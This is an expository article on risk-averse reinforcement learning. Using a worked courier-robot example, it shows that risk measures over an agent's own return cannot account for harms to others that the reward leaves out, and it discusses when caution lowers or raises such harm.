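# Harms Left Out of the Reward, and Why an Agent's Caution About Its Own Return Does Not Price Them

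## Returns, risk measures and harms left out of the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions produce the most numerical reward. The standard agent maximizes its average total reward, so it accepts a small chance of a very bad result whenever doing so raises the average. Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the average with an objective that gives bad results more weight. An agent trained this way gives up some average reward for fewer or milder losses.

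The losses here are losses of reward. A delivery robot can also injure a pedestrian or crack a shop window, and whether that damage lowers its reward depends on what its designers chose to record. To work out how far an agent's caution about its own reward extends to people and things outside that reward, we can draw on finance, where most common risk measures come from, and on the economics of damage to third parties.

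### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each situation the agent can recognize, the policy specifies either the next action or the probability of each possible action. After each action, the environment (everything outside the agent) returns a single number, the reward. In the introductory chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe maximizing total reward as the agent's sole objective and conclude that the reward signal defines which events are good or bad for the agent.

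The designer writes the reward signal. In an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an office robot that collects empty soda cans gets a reward of 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Sutton and Barto mention that one might also subtract reward when such a robot bumps into things or when somebody yells at it, but the method doesn't require this.

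The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one run of its task. Designers usually discount later rewards, so that

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where G is the return, R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% as much. Usage varies a little. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a field in which the word "safe" covers more than one aim, reserve "return" for the expected total. Most authors mean the total of a single run, and only on that meaning can one speak of a distribution of returns.

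The return distribution of a policy lists its possible returns with their probabilities. One policy can yield different returns on different runs because chance enters through the environment and sometimes through the policy itself. A courier robot, for example, has to deliver a parcel and can choose among three routes, each of which amounts to a policy. On the main road it usually arrives early and earns a return of 10, but one time in ten a traffic jam makes it miss the delivery window, and it earns 0. A footpath is slower and yields 8 every time. A side street is slower still and yields 7 every time. The main road's return distribution has two entries, and each of the other routes has one, with probability 1.

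The mean return on the main road is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, against 8 and 7 for the other routes, so a courier that maximizes expected return takes the main road. It would keep taking it until the chance of a jam reached one in five. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) calls this objective risk-neutral and warns that it may be inadequate for high-stakes uses such as medical treatment and transportation, where the variability of returns also matters. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people do not seem to choose by the mean.

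*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common form for the alternatives. An objective assigns one number to each return distribution, and the agent's problem is to find the policy whose distribution gets the highest number. Expected return is one such objective.

### Three forms of risk aversion

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number, giving extra weight to bad outcomes or to spread. Mortensen and Talebi follow the finance convention, in which a higher number means higher risk. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025), a paper on routing and other tasks that need reliable returns, uses the opposite convention, in which a higher number is better and the agent maximizes it. Farhi's convention is more convenient for comparing routes.

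**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average return within the worst fraction α of cases. Write q(u) for the u-quantile, the return that marks off the worst fraction u of runs. Then

CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du.

At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the courier's trips on the main road are exactly the jams, so CVaR is their average return, 0. On the footpath and the side street, the worst tenth of trips have the same return as the rest, so CVaR is 8 for the footpath and 7 for the side street. The main road's CVaR rises with α. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of trips is half jams and half ordinary deliveries, and CVaR is 5. At α = 0.5 it reaches 8, the same as the footpath's, and at α = 1 it is the mean return over all trips.

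Many papers, including *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), define CVaR more briefly as the expected return given that the return is at or below the α-quantile. Farhi notes that this definition agrees with the integral when the quantile function is strictly increasing. The condition matters in the courier example. At α = 0.2, the quantile on the main road is 10. Every trip returns 10 or less, so the brief definition averages over all of them and gives 9, but the correct value is 5.

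Greenberg and colleagues also showed that training can fail to find the route an objective favors. They ran CVaR agents in a maze with much the same trade-off as the courier's. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short way crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short way has the best mean return and the long way the best CVaR, but a standard training method for CVaR failed to find the long way. It updated the policy only on the worst few percent of runs, all of which had met a guard or never reached the target, so it never learned from a successful detour. The team's own algorithm did learn the detour. It started out risk-neutral, gradually tightened the risk level and oversampled episodes with difficult conditions.

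**A variance penalty** scores a policy by

E(G) − k · Var(G),

where E(G) is the mean return, Var(G) is the average squared distance of the return from that mean, and k sets how much mean return the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance. On the main road the variance is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9. With k = ½ the score comes to 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. The other routes have no variance and keep their 8 and 7. A much smaller penalty would already have moved the courier, since any k above 1/9 puts the footpath ahead.

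*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) contrasts CVaR, which concerns the tail of the distribution, with a variance penalty, which limits overall spread. The paper presents limiting overall spread as an advantage for manufacturing and process control, because engineers there already think in terms of process variability and want one parameter they can interpret. García and Fernández object that variance can understate rare but extreme losses and that it penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones.

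To see how a variance penalty counts good surprises against the agent, suppose that one customer in ten on the side street gave a tip, so that the return was 7 on nine trips out of ten and 17 on the tenth. No trip would be worse than before, and the mean would rise from 7 to 8. But the variance would rise from 0 to 9, and at k = ½ the score would fall from 7 to 3.5. Under Mortensen and Talebi's formal definition of a risk measure, an outcome that is at least as good in every case must not count as riskier. The plain variance penalty breaks that condition, although they list the penalty among their examples.

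**Exponential utility** came into this field with Howard and Matheson's work of 1972. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function,

u(g) = −e^(−λg),

which rises with the return g but ever more slowly, so that losing a given amount lowers utility by more than gaining the same amount raises it. The risk coefficient λ, a positive number, sets how strong the effect is. Utilities themselves are hard to read, so it helps to convert the result back into units of return. The certainty equivalent of a policy is the sure return c that has the same expected utility as the policy's uncertain one. Setting e^(−λc) equal to E(e^(−λG)) and solving for c gives

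c = −(1/λ) ln E(e^(−λG)),

a quantity that also goes by the name of entropic risk.

With λ = 0.5, an ordinary main-road trip contributes e^(−5), about 0.0067, and a jam contributes e⁰ = 1, nearly 150 times as much. The expectation is 0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.106, and the certainty equivalent is −2 ln 0.106, about 4.5. A courier with this coefficient would prefer any sure return above about 4.5 to the main road. A sure return is its own certainty equivalent, so the footpath stays at 8 and the side street at 7.

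As λ shrinks toward 0, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst possible return. For small λ it is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, an approximation that García and Fernández derive (with the opposite sign for the coefficient). This approximation does not explain why the variance penalty and exponential utility both give the courier a score of 4.5, which is a coincidence. At λ = 0.5 it gives 9 − 0.25 × 9 = 6.75, far from the exact value, because it ignores how lopsided the main road's distribution is. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* notes a related practical problem with exponential utility, that its coefficient has no direct interpretation in terms of variance. The values can also grow exponentially with the coefficient and cause numerical trouble.

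In tasks with many steps, the designer must also decide whether to apply the chosen risk measure once, to the total return, or at every step, to the return still to come. Mortensen and Talebi observe that an agent using the first method may pass through high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control, and that applying the measure at every step can make the agent more cautious, sometimes excessively so. Wang and colleagues prefer to use the total return because it is easier to interpret, and think the stepwise method can make an agent either too cautious or not cautious enough. The courier picks a route once and then learns its return, so the two methods are equivalent in its case.

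### Side effects, externalities and omitted harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known example of damage that a reward leaves out. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The paper argues more generally that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. An agent that optimizes such an objective might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

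A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it, or record breakages in a cost channel, a signal separate from the reward. But Amodei and colleagues argue that the robot could disrupt its environment in many other ways, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalize them all.

Several terms for damage of this kind overlap but differ in meaning. A side effect is a change that the agent causes in its surroundings and that is not part of its task. The broken vase is one, but so is a draft from the robot's fan that everybody in the room enjoys. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. In reinforcement learning the agent decides, so the others are all the people whose losses are not subtracted from its return, and they may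 well include its owner. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, which they want to avoid; if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it. They still expect side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room or a street may already reflect what people want.

The proxy can also fail in the other direction. If a robot cuts down a tree as instructed and a neighbor loses the shade, the neighbor is worse off, even though cutting it down was the task itself and not a side effect.

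An omitted harm is damage that matters to people but does not enter the reward that the agent optimizes. Whether such damage is omitted depends on what the reward includes, not on who suffers it or whether it belongs to the task. The broken vase is an omitted harm as long as the reward concerns only the box. If the designer subtracts an amount from the reward for breaking the vase, the breakage is still a side effect but no longer an omitted harm.

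### The courier's three routes

The courier robot injures a pedestrian on 2% of its trips along the footpath, and the reward leaves this harm out. The parcel still arrives on time, and the return is 8 with or without the injury. The robot harms nobody on the main road or the side street.

| Route | Return | Harm outside the reward | Mean return | CVaR, worst 10% | Mean minus half the variance | Certainty equivalent, λ = 0.5 |
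|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1 | none | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | about 4.5 |
| Footpath | 8 for certain | 200 with probability 0.02 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Side street | 7 for certain | none | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The figure of 200 means that someone who weighed the harm against the return would give up 200 units of return, the total from twenty good trips on the main road, to prevent one such injury. In practice, designers seldom have such an exchange rate, and some would deny that injuries have one. Assuming one here allows harm and return to go into the same sum.

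## Why a risk measure over the return cannot register an omitted harm

Suppose the courier finds a fourth route, across a private garden. It takes as long as the side street and so returns 7 on every trip, but the robot's wheels wreck the garden, which is worth 50 in the same units. Because the reward covers only the delivery, a courier that maximizes expected return has no reason to prefer the side street, and neither does a risk-averse courier, whichever risk measure its designer picks and however cautious the setting.

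### Equal return distributions, equal scores

A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which events produce them ("law" is a mathematician's word for a probability distribution). Written out, with ρ for the risk measure:

if X and Y have the same distribution, then ρ(X) = ρ(Y).

CVaR, the variance penalty and exponential utility each depend only on the possible returns and their probabilities. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2022) calls this property distribution-invariance and considers only risk measures that have it.

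Let policies A and B have returns G_A and G_B, and let H_A and H_B be the harms they do to others, which the reward omits. Suppose that G_A and G_B have the same distribution. Then ρ(G_A) = ρ(G_B) by law invariance. The agent ranks policies by ρ(G), so it ranks A and B equally whatever the values of H_A and H_B, even if H_A is 0 and H_B is a million.

A full description of a policy's returns and harms would be a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two. Summing over the harms leaves the return distribution, and many different joint distributions leave the same one. The risk measure is computed from the return distribution alone, so no step in its formula, however pessimistic, can recover the information about harm.

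A tie is the mildest consequence of leaving out the harm. Liang and Luo's definition of a risk measure also requires that adding a sure amount to every outcome raise the score by that amount, and the variance penalty meets this condition too. If the way through the garden were quicker and returned 7.01, it would score 7.01 at every level of CVaR, every variance penalty and every coefficient of exponential utility. The courier would choose it over the side street every time, doing 50 units of damage to gain 0.01 units of return, because the damage does not count in the score.

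Law invariance has a good rationale in finance. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, argue that when two uncertain amounts have the same distribution, any remaining difference between them lies in their mathematical representation, not in the risk. They add that observing an amount repeatedly can reveal only its distribution. Both arguments assume that the amount already includes everything that matters, which is often reasonable for an investor's profit. But the difference between the side street and the garden is real, and anyone can observe it directly, even though the return leaves it out.

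Giving up law invariance would not separate the side street from the garden route. A measure without that property could count a loss in the rain more heavily than the same loss in sunshine, and it might well separate two policies with equal return distributions. But these two routes return 7 in every event, so any rule whose only input is the return must score them alike. Giving extra weight to the trips on which a garden gets wrecked would not change this, because both routes return 7 on those trips too.

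### Likelier, but worth the same

CVaR has a second form that shows what risk aversion does change. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write it as the lowest expected return over a set of altered probabilities. If outcome i has return gᵢ and true probability pᵢ, then

CVaR at level α = min over q of Σ qᵢgᵢ, where the qᵢ are probabilities and qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α.

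CVaR is also the lowest expected return an opponent could cause by shifting probability toward bad outcomes without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. On the main road at α = 0.2, the opponent can multiply the chance of a jam by at most 5, from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected return then drops to 5, the same as the average over the worst fifth of trips. At α = 0.1 the opponent can make the jam certain, and CVaR is 0. As α approaches 0, the limit on the multiplier disappears and CVaR approaches the worst possible return.

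The same opponent cannot change the expected return on the footpath, where the return is 8 with or without an injury. At α = 0.02 the opponent may multiply the 2% chance of an injury by 50, which makes an injury certain. The robot then injures somebody on every trip, and the expected return is still 8.

Exponential utility has a similar form, with a charge in place of the limit. Adapted to the courier's notation, the formula in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) is

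c = min over q of [ Σ qᵢgᵢ + (1/λ) Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ],

where c is the certainty equivalent. The second sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of q from p. It is 0 when the opponent leaves the probabilities alone and grows as q moves away from p. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) has the mirror image for losses, a maximum with the charge subtracted. A larger λ makes the agent more risk-averse because it makes each departure from the true probabilities cheaper.

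The opponent's best choice is to set each qᵢ in proportion to pᵢe^(−λgᵢ). On the main road with λ = 0.5, this raises the chance of a jam from 10% to about 94%. The expected return falls to about 0.57 and the charge is about 3.92. Their sum is 4.49, the certainty equivalent that the previous section rounded to 4.5. On the footpath, the factor e^(−8λ) is the same with and without an injury, so it cancels. The chance of an injury therefore stays at exactly 2% for every λ, which means that an agent with exponential utility does not treat the injury as more likely than it is, however risk-averse the agent is.

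Many risk measures can be written this way. Wang and Chapman (2021), in the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, note that every real-valued coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some family of distributions. A coherent measure satisfies four conditions, including that a larger loss never counts as less risky and that doubling all the amounts doubles the risk. CVaR is coherent. Exponential utility fails the doubling condition, so it is not coherent, but it belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) gives the corresponding statement for convex measures, where the expectation includes a penalty for departing from a reference distribution.

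In all these forms, stronger risk aversion gives the opponent more freedom over the probabilities but does not change the returns gᵢ, which the reward function sets. At the extreme, the agent compares only the worst possible return of each route. The garden's worst return is 7, which is higher than the main road's 0 and equal to the side street's 7, so even then the agent has no reason to avoid the garden.

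### Variance penalties and stepwise risk

The variance penalty cannot be written as a worst case over reweighted probabilities. Under any such worst case, a policy that does better in every event must score at least as high, and the variance penalty violated this condition in the example of the side street's tips. The indifference proof still applies because it does not rely on reweighting. The mean and variance depend only on the return distribution, so the side street and the garden route each score 7 − k × 0 = 7.

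Stepwise objectives need more care, because they are not, in general, law-invariant in the total return. Wang and Chapman call them nested risk measures. For a run with three rewards, such an objective has the form

ν₀(R₁ + ν₁(R₂ + ν₂(R₃))),

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards and each ν is a risk measure that the agent applies to what is still uncertain at that step.

Two policies with the same return distribution can get different nested scores. Suppose that jams on the main road build up in two stages. The traffic thickens one time in five, and half of those times it becomes a jam. The chance of a jam is still one in ten, so the return distribution is unchanged. The nested score applies CVaR at α = 0.5 at each stage. Once the traffic has thickened, the worst half of the possible continuations are all jams, so the value at that point is 0. From the start, the trip is therefore worth 0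 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8, and the worst half of that distribution averages 6. If the courier had learned about the jam all at once, the nested score would have been 8.

So the timing of information matters here as well as the distribution of the total. Beiglböck and colleagues call a dynamic risk measure time-consistent if it can be computed backward, step by step, as in the formula above. Suppose a time-consistent measure depends only on the distribution of the final amount and on how information about it arrives. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, such a measure must consist of ordinary law-invariant measures, one for each step. The indifference result then holds in a slightly weaker form, in which two policies tie if their returns have the same distribution and become known in the same way over time. This condition does not involve harm either. On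 the side street and in the garden, the return is certain from the outset, so there is nothing to learn along the way, and both routes score 7.

Beiglböck and colleagues also require their measures to be "relevant", which means that any loss with a nonzero chance of happening must count as a positive risk. A loss here is a reduction in the amount being assessed, which is the courier's return. Wrecking the garden doesn't reduce that return, so the requirement doesn't make the measure count the damage.

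An injury could still change a nested score if it gave early information about the return. For example, hitting a pedestrian might make the courier more likely to arrive late and so earn a lower return. A flashing road sign that gave the same information would change the score by the same amount.

The complication does not arise for exponential utility. In a 2009 theorem, Kupper and Schachermayer showed that, among risk measures that are both time-consistent and relevant, only exponential utility and its limiting cases, the mean and the worst possible outcome, depend solely on the distribution of the final amount. Beiglböck and colleagues give a new proof for finite horizons. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data an agent needs to learn under a stepwise version of exponential utility.

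### Worst-case worlds

Robust optimization looks more promising at first because it prepares the agent for errors in the designer's model, and those errors might include leaving out the garden.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that CVaR is already a form of robustness. The paper considers an opponent who, at each step of a run, can multiply the probabilities of what happens next. The product of these multipliers along any one course of events cannot exceed a limit η, so the opponent has to spread the interference over the run and cannot make the worst happen at every step. The highest expected cost the opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/η. With η = 10, for instance, preparing for this opponent is the same as minimizing the average of the worst tenth of costs. The opponent can change what follows an action,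 but not the cost of each action in each situation.

Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm on a related decomposition of CVaR, but Hau and colleagues later proved that the algorithm can miss the best policy no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. It picks the best action separately for each shift in probabilities that the opponent might make, whereas a real policy has to be fixed before the opponent moves. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a decision problem in which no single policy of the type the algorithm looks for is best at every initial risk level. These flaws affect the search for a policy, but the argument about omitted harm depends only on the reweighting form giving the right CVaR for any fixed policy, which it still does.

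Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, represent an agent's uncertainty about its environment as a probability distribution over possible models, and apply a coherent risk measure across those models at every step. They prove that this amounts to preparing for the worst reweighting of the models. For the courier, the models might differ in how slippery the footpath is or how often pedestrians step out, and the trained agent would plan for more collisions than its designer expected. But all the models share one reward function, so an injury which that function omits subtracts nothing in any model, including the worst. Queeney and Benosman handle safety through a separate cost function with a budget, and their method is robust only with respect to the harms that function includes.

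### What a distributional critic learns

Many reinforcement-learning agents contain a critic, a component that predicts future return. An ordinary critic predicts the mean. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the whole distribution, and the designer can apply CVaR or another risk measure to it. The distribution contains far more information about rare events than the mean does, but only about their effect on the return, which excludes any harm the reward leaves out.

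The critic's training target prevents it from registering the omitted harm. As Liang and Luo describe the method, the critic predicts the distribution of the return from a given situation and action by taking the return distributions of the situations that might follow, weighting each by its probability, and shifting the result by the immediate reward. If two situations differ only in whether the garden is intact, and the same rewards follow with the same probabilities, the correct prediction is the same for both. For the garden route, that prediction is a single spike at 7, and further training only makes the spike sharper. The robot's camera may show the flattened flower beds clearly, but distinguishing them from healthy ones would not make the critic's predictions more accurate.

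Ávila Pires and colleagues give the agent some memory as well. They add a quantity called stock to its description of the current situation, which records the rewards so far, adjusted for discounting. With it, the agent can optimize CVaR and other objectives that a policy based on the current situation alone could not. A courier that has crossed the garden has the same stock as one that took the side street. Their framework also allows several reward signals at once, and a designer could use one of them for damage to gardens. The critic would then learn about the damage because the designer had chosen to record it.

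### Where the literature says so

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) state this conclusion as a remark, without proof, in the review of related work in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They write that penalizing risk can help an agent avoid low-reward states, such as getting trapped or damaged, but does not discourage it from damaging its environment if the reward function leaves that damage out. One of their two examples of penalizing risk is the paper by Chow and colleagues.

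In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step. A box stands in the way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it, and a slightly longer path pushes it aside, where it can still be moved. They scored behavior from 0 for the corner to 1 for the longer path, and an agent trained on the reward alone scored 0. They did not test a risk-averse agent, but the setup implies that it would make the same choice. Moves have no random element, so each path's return is certain, and CVaR or any of the other measures would rank the shorter path first.

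Risk-averse agents do avoid harm when the reward includes it. In the maze that Greenberg and colleagues built, the CVaR agent learned to keep away from the guard because the guard took points from the agent's own return. If the guard had taken the same points from a bystander, the short route would have had the best CVaR as well as the best mean. Wang and Chapman give an example in which the cost is a harm to others. A city drainage system with automated valves releases water into a sewer that can overflow and discharge untreated wastewater into the environment, and the cost is the volume released. Minimizing the average of the worst 1% of these releases therefore protects the environment. Wang and Chapman also adopt the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which excludes damage to anything that appears in no objective.

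### What the result leaves open

The indifference result assumes one fixed reward function and two policies with the same return distribution and, for nested measures, the same flow of information about the return. Either assumption can fail. Some harms affect the reward indirectly. If uprooted plants sometimes jammed the courier's wheels and made it late, the garden route would no longer return 7 for certain, and the courier's caution would indirectly affect the garden, for better or worse. The agent may also be unsure which reward function is right. If it gives some probability to a function that penalizes damage to gardens, the route's return is uncertain even when the agent knows exactly what its wheels will do, and a risk measure that covers this uncertainty can count the damage against the route.

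## When caution about one's own losses lowers or raises harm to others

Caution changes which policy an agent picks, so it can change how much harm the agent does even when the reward leaves that harm out. In the courier example, caution increases the harm. A courier that maximizes expected return takes the main road and injures nobody. The three risk-averse couriers, one using CVaR at 10%, one a variance penalty at k = ½ and one exponential utility at λ = 0.5, all take the footpath to avoid traffic jams, and each injures a pedestrian on one trip in fifty.

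The expected harm on the footpath is 0.02 × 200 = 4 per trip. Subtracting expected harm from mean return leaves 4 for the footpath, 9 for the main road and 7 for the side street. By taking the footpath instead of the main road, the cautious robot gives up one unit of mean return and avoids a one-in-ten chance of earning nothing, while pedestrians take on four units of expected harm. The side street's return is also certain, but it is one unit lower than the footpath's, and none of the three objectives gives the robot a reason to accept the lower return.

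A little caution is enough to produce this result. Under CVaR the courier moves to the footpath once α drops below 0.5, and under exponential utility once λ exceeds about 0.15. Expected harm jumps from 0 to 4 at either threshold and stays there, because the courier prefers a sure 8 to a sure 7 at every level of caution.

### When the collision also damages the robot

Risk aversion does much better if the robot suffers in the same accident. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian also damages the courier, and that the damage takes 20 off its return. The footpath now returns 8 on 98% of trips and −12 on the other 2%. Its mean return falls by only 0.4, to 7.6. Its CVaR falls much further. Of every hundred trips, the worst ten consist of two collisions and eight ordinary deliveries, so

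CVaR at level 0.1 = (2 × (−12) + 8 × 8) / 10 = 4.

The CVaR has fallen from 8 to 4, a drop exactly equal to the expected harm to pedestrians. The courier values the footpath as if its reward subtracted that harm in full, although the reward still records only the courier's own damage. Its best route is now the side street, at 7. The other two cautious couriers also move there, since the footpath scores about 3.7 with the variance penalty and about −4.2 with exponential utility.

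The risk-neutral courier is still on the main road, where it harms nobody either. Caution can prevent an injury if the main road is closed. The risk-neutral courier then takes the footpath, where its expected return is 7.6 against 7 on the side street, while the cautious couriers take the side street. Counting both the harm to others and the damage to the robot, the footpath is worth 3.6 and the side street 7, so caution is clearly better for everyone together. The risk-neutral courier would leave the footpath only if it lost more than 50 in a collision, but a loss of just over 5 is enough to move the CVaR courier.

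### What the robot's own loss can and cannot price

Let a harmful event have probability p, cost the agent L and cost other people H. In the worst-case form of CVaR, the opponent can raise the event's probability to p/α at most, and never above 1. The event can therefore lower the agent's CVaR by at most

L × min(p/α, 1).

For a risk-neutral agent the fall is pL. Caution thus multiplies the weight the agent gives its own loss by up to 1/α, which is 10 for the courier. H appears in neither expression, so the agent takes the harm into account only through its own loss in the same event.

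The footpath reaches the maximum because only collisions make its return vary. Elsewhere the weight depends on how often the harmful event falls among the agent's worst outcomes. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007), which covers how banks divide their total risk among their parts, gives the relevant formula using CVaR's other name, expected shortfall. Each part contributes its average result in the cases where the bank as a whole does worst. If we treat collision damage as one part of the courier's return, it contributes L times the share of the worst trips that include a collision, which on the footpath is 20 × 0.2 = 4.

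That share can also be zero. Suppose the courier knocks over a cyclist on 5% of main-road trips, always when traffic is moving freely, and loses 2 each time. Those trips still return 8, far more than a jam, so the worst tenth of trips are still all jams and the CVaR is still 0. The mean return falls by 0.1, so the risk-neutral courier gives the cyclist's injury a little weight, while the cautious one gives it none.

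In the footpath example, the fall in CVaR equalled the expected harm pH only by coincidence. When p is no larger than α, the two are equal only if L = αH. In a real robot, L depends on how the machine is built, α on how cautious its designer wants it to be, and H on what happens to the pedestrian.

Changing any one of these numbers breaks the match:

| Change to the footpath example | Fall in the courier's CVaR | Expected harm to pedestrians |
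|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Each injury is ten times as bad for the pedestrian | 4 | 40 |
| A sturdier robot loses 2 per collision | 0.4 | 4 |
| The designer sets α at 2% | 20 | 4 |
| Injuries happen on half of all trips | 20 | 100 |

In the last row, collisions already fill the worst tenth of trips, so further collisions do not lower the courier's CVaR. It is −12 whether injuries occur on 10% of footpath trips or 50%. The sturdier robot goes back to the footpath, which scores 7.6. A bumper that protected the robot but not the pedestrian would have that effect.

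### Shared losses, risk transfer and doing less

Private risk is the risk of loss to the agent's return, and external risk is the risk of loss to everyone else. A cautious agent favors policies with low private risk. This lowers external risk if the policies that endanger the agent also endanger other people, but raises it if the agent's safest policies are dangerous to others.

When a loss is shared, the same accident hurts both the agent and others, so an agent that avoids it for its own sake also protects them. In risk transfer, the agent avoids a danger to itself by endangering someone else, as when the courier avoids traffic jams by taking a route with more pedestrians. An agent can also reduce its own risk by doing less, such as by driving slowly, turning down jobs or staying in the depot. This prevents most of the harm it would do by acting, but a patient waiting for medicine is worse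 off if the courier stays in the depot.

### A car that avoids its own crashes

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car to drive fast over an outdoor course. Its reward was its speed toward the next checkpoint. Several critics predicted the distribution of its return, and the car maximized the CVaR of their combined prediction. Disagreement among the critics widened that distribution, so the car also avoided unfamiliar situations. Its speed limit started low and rose as the critics' uncertainty fell.

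With the cautious method, the car failed twice during training, never above 2 meters per second, while with a standard risk-neutral method it failed four times, twice above that speed. The cautious method also produced a faster car, at 3.32 meters per second compared with 2.92. The failure counts are tiny, but simulations with five runs per method showed the same pattern. Average rollovers fell from 287 to 69 on flat ground and from 363 to 100 on bumpy ground. Without the gradual speed limit, the averages were 108 and 152, so the limit accounts for only part of the improvement.

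The avoided crashes would have damaged the car, interrupted its training and required a person to reset it. A bystander near the course would also benefit from fewer rollovers, which is the shared-loss case. But the reward contains no term for bystanders, and the car's higher average speed gives it about 29% more kinetic energy, so it would hit a person harder.

A collision between two vehicles is a more direct example of a shared loss, since it usually damages both. Slumbers, Mguni and McAleer (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents minimize the variance in reward that other agents' behavior could cause. In a driving simulation, their agents crashed one-seventh as often as those using the best competing method.

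RACER also shows that too much caution can make an agent do less. Stachowicz and Levine number their risk levels in the opposite direction, with values near 1 the most cautious. At 0.9 the car outperformed a risk-neutral one, but from 0.95 upward its performance dropped sharply. In the guarded maze, the standard CVaR method that Greenberg and colleagues tested learned to avoid the short path but did not learn to take the long one, so its agent avoided the guard but did not complete its task.

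Caution can lead agents to do more when they work together. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyzes games in which players share a reward but each bears a private cost for its own effort. In one class of these games, more risk-averse players contribute more, which raises both the shared reward and their private costs. In other games, risk aversion only makes players conservative and lowers performance.

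### Protection at other people's expense

Economists have studied risk transfer as a problem of self-protection. Shogren and Crocker (1991), in *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, distinguish protection that moves a harm to somebody else from protection that filters or dilutes it. They show that parties acting separately overprotect themselves in the first case and underprotect themselves in the second. For example, the owner of a levee that sends floodwater onto the next farm weighs the cost of building against the benefit to their own farm and ignores the neighbor's loss, so they build it too high. If the protection instead reduces the flood for everybody, the owner ignores the neighbor's gain and builds too little. Shogren and Crocker also show that overprotection gets worse when a more powerful party can move first.

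The best-measured example of such a transfer is buying a heavier vehicle for safety. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more, so extra weight protects the people inside a vehicle and endangers the people it hits. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people occurred. Replacing a million cars with light trucks led to 34 to 93 more deaths a year among car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

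An earlier working paper with the same main title, by White (2002), used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999, including about 136,000 two-vehicle crashes that involved a car. White estimated how the chance of a death in one vehicle depended on the other vehicle's type, allowing for weather, road type, speeding, negligence, age and seat belts. The ratios in that version were lower, at 2.6 for light trucks and 0.44 for SUVs. The SUV ratio would mean that SUVs prevented more fatal crashes for their occupants than they caused for others, but it is weak evidence because the SUV sample contained only 16 fatal crashes.

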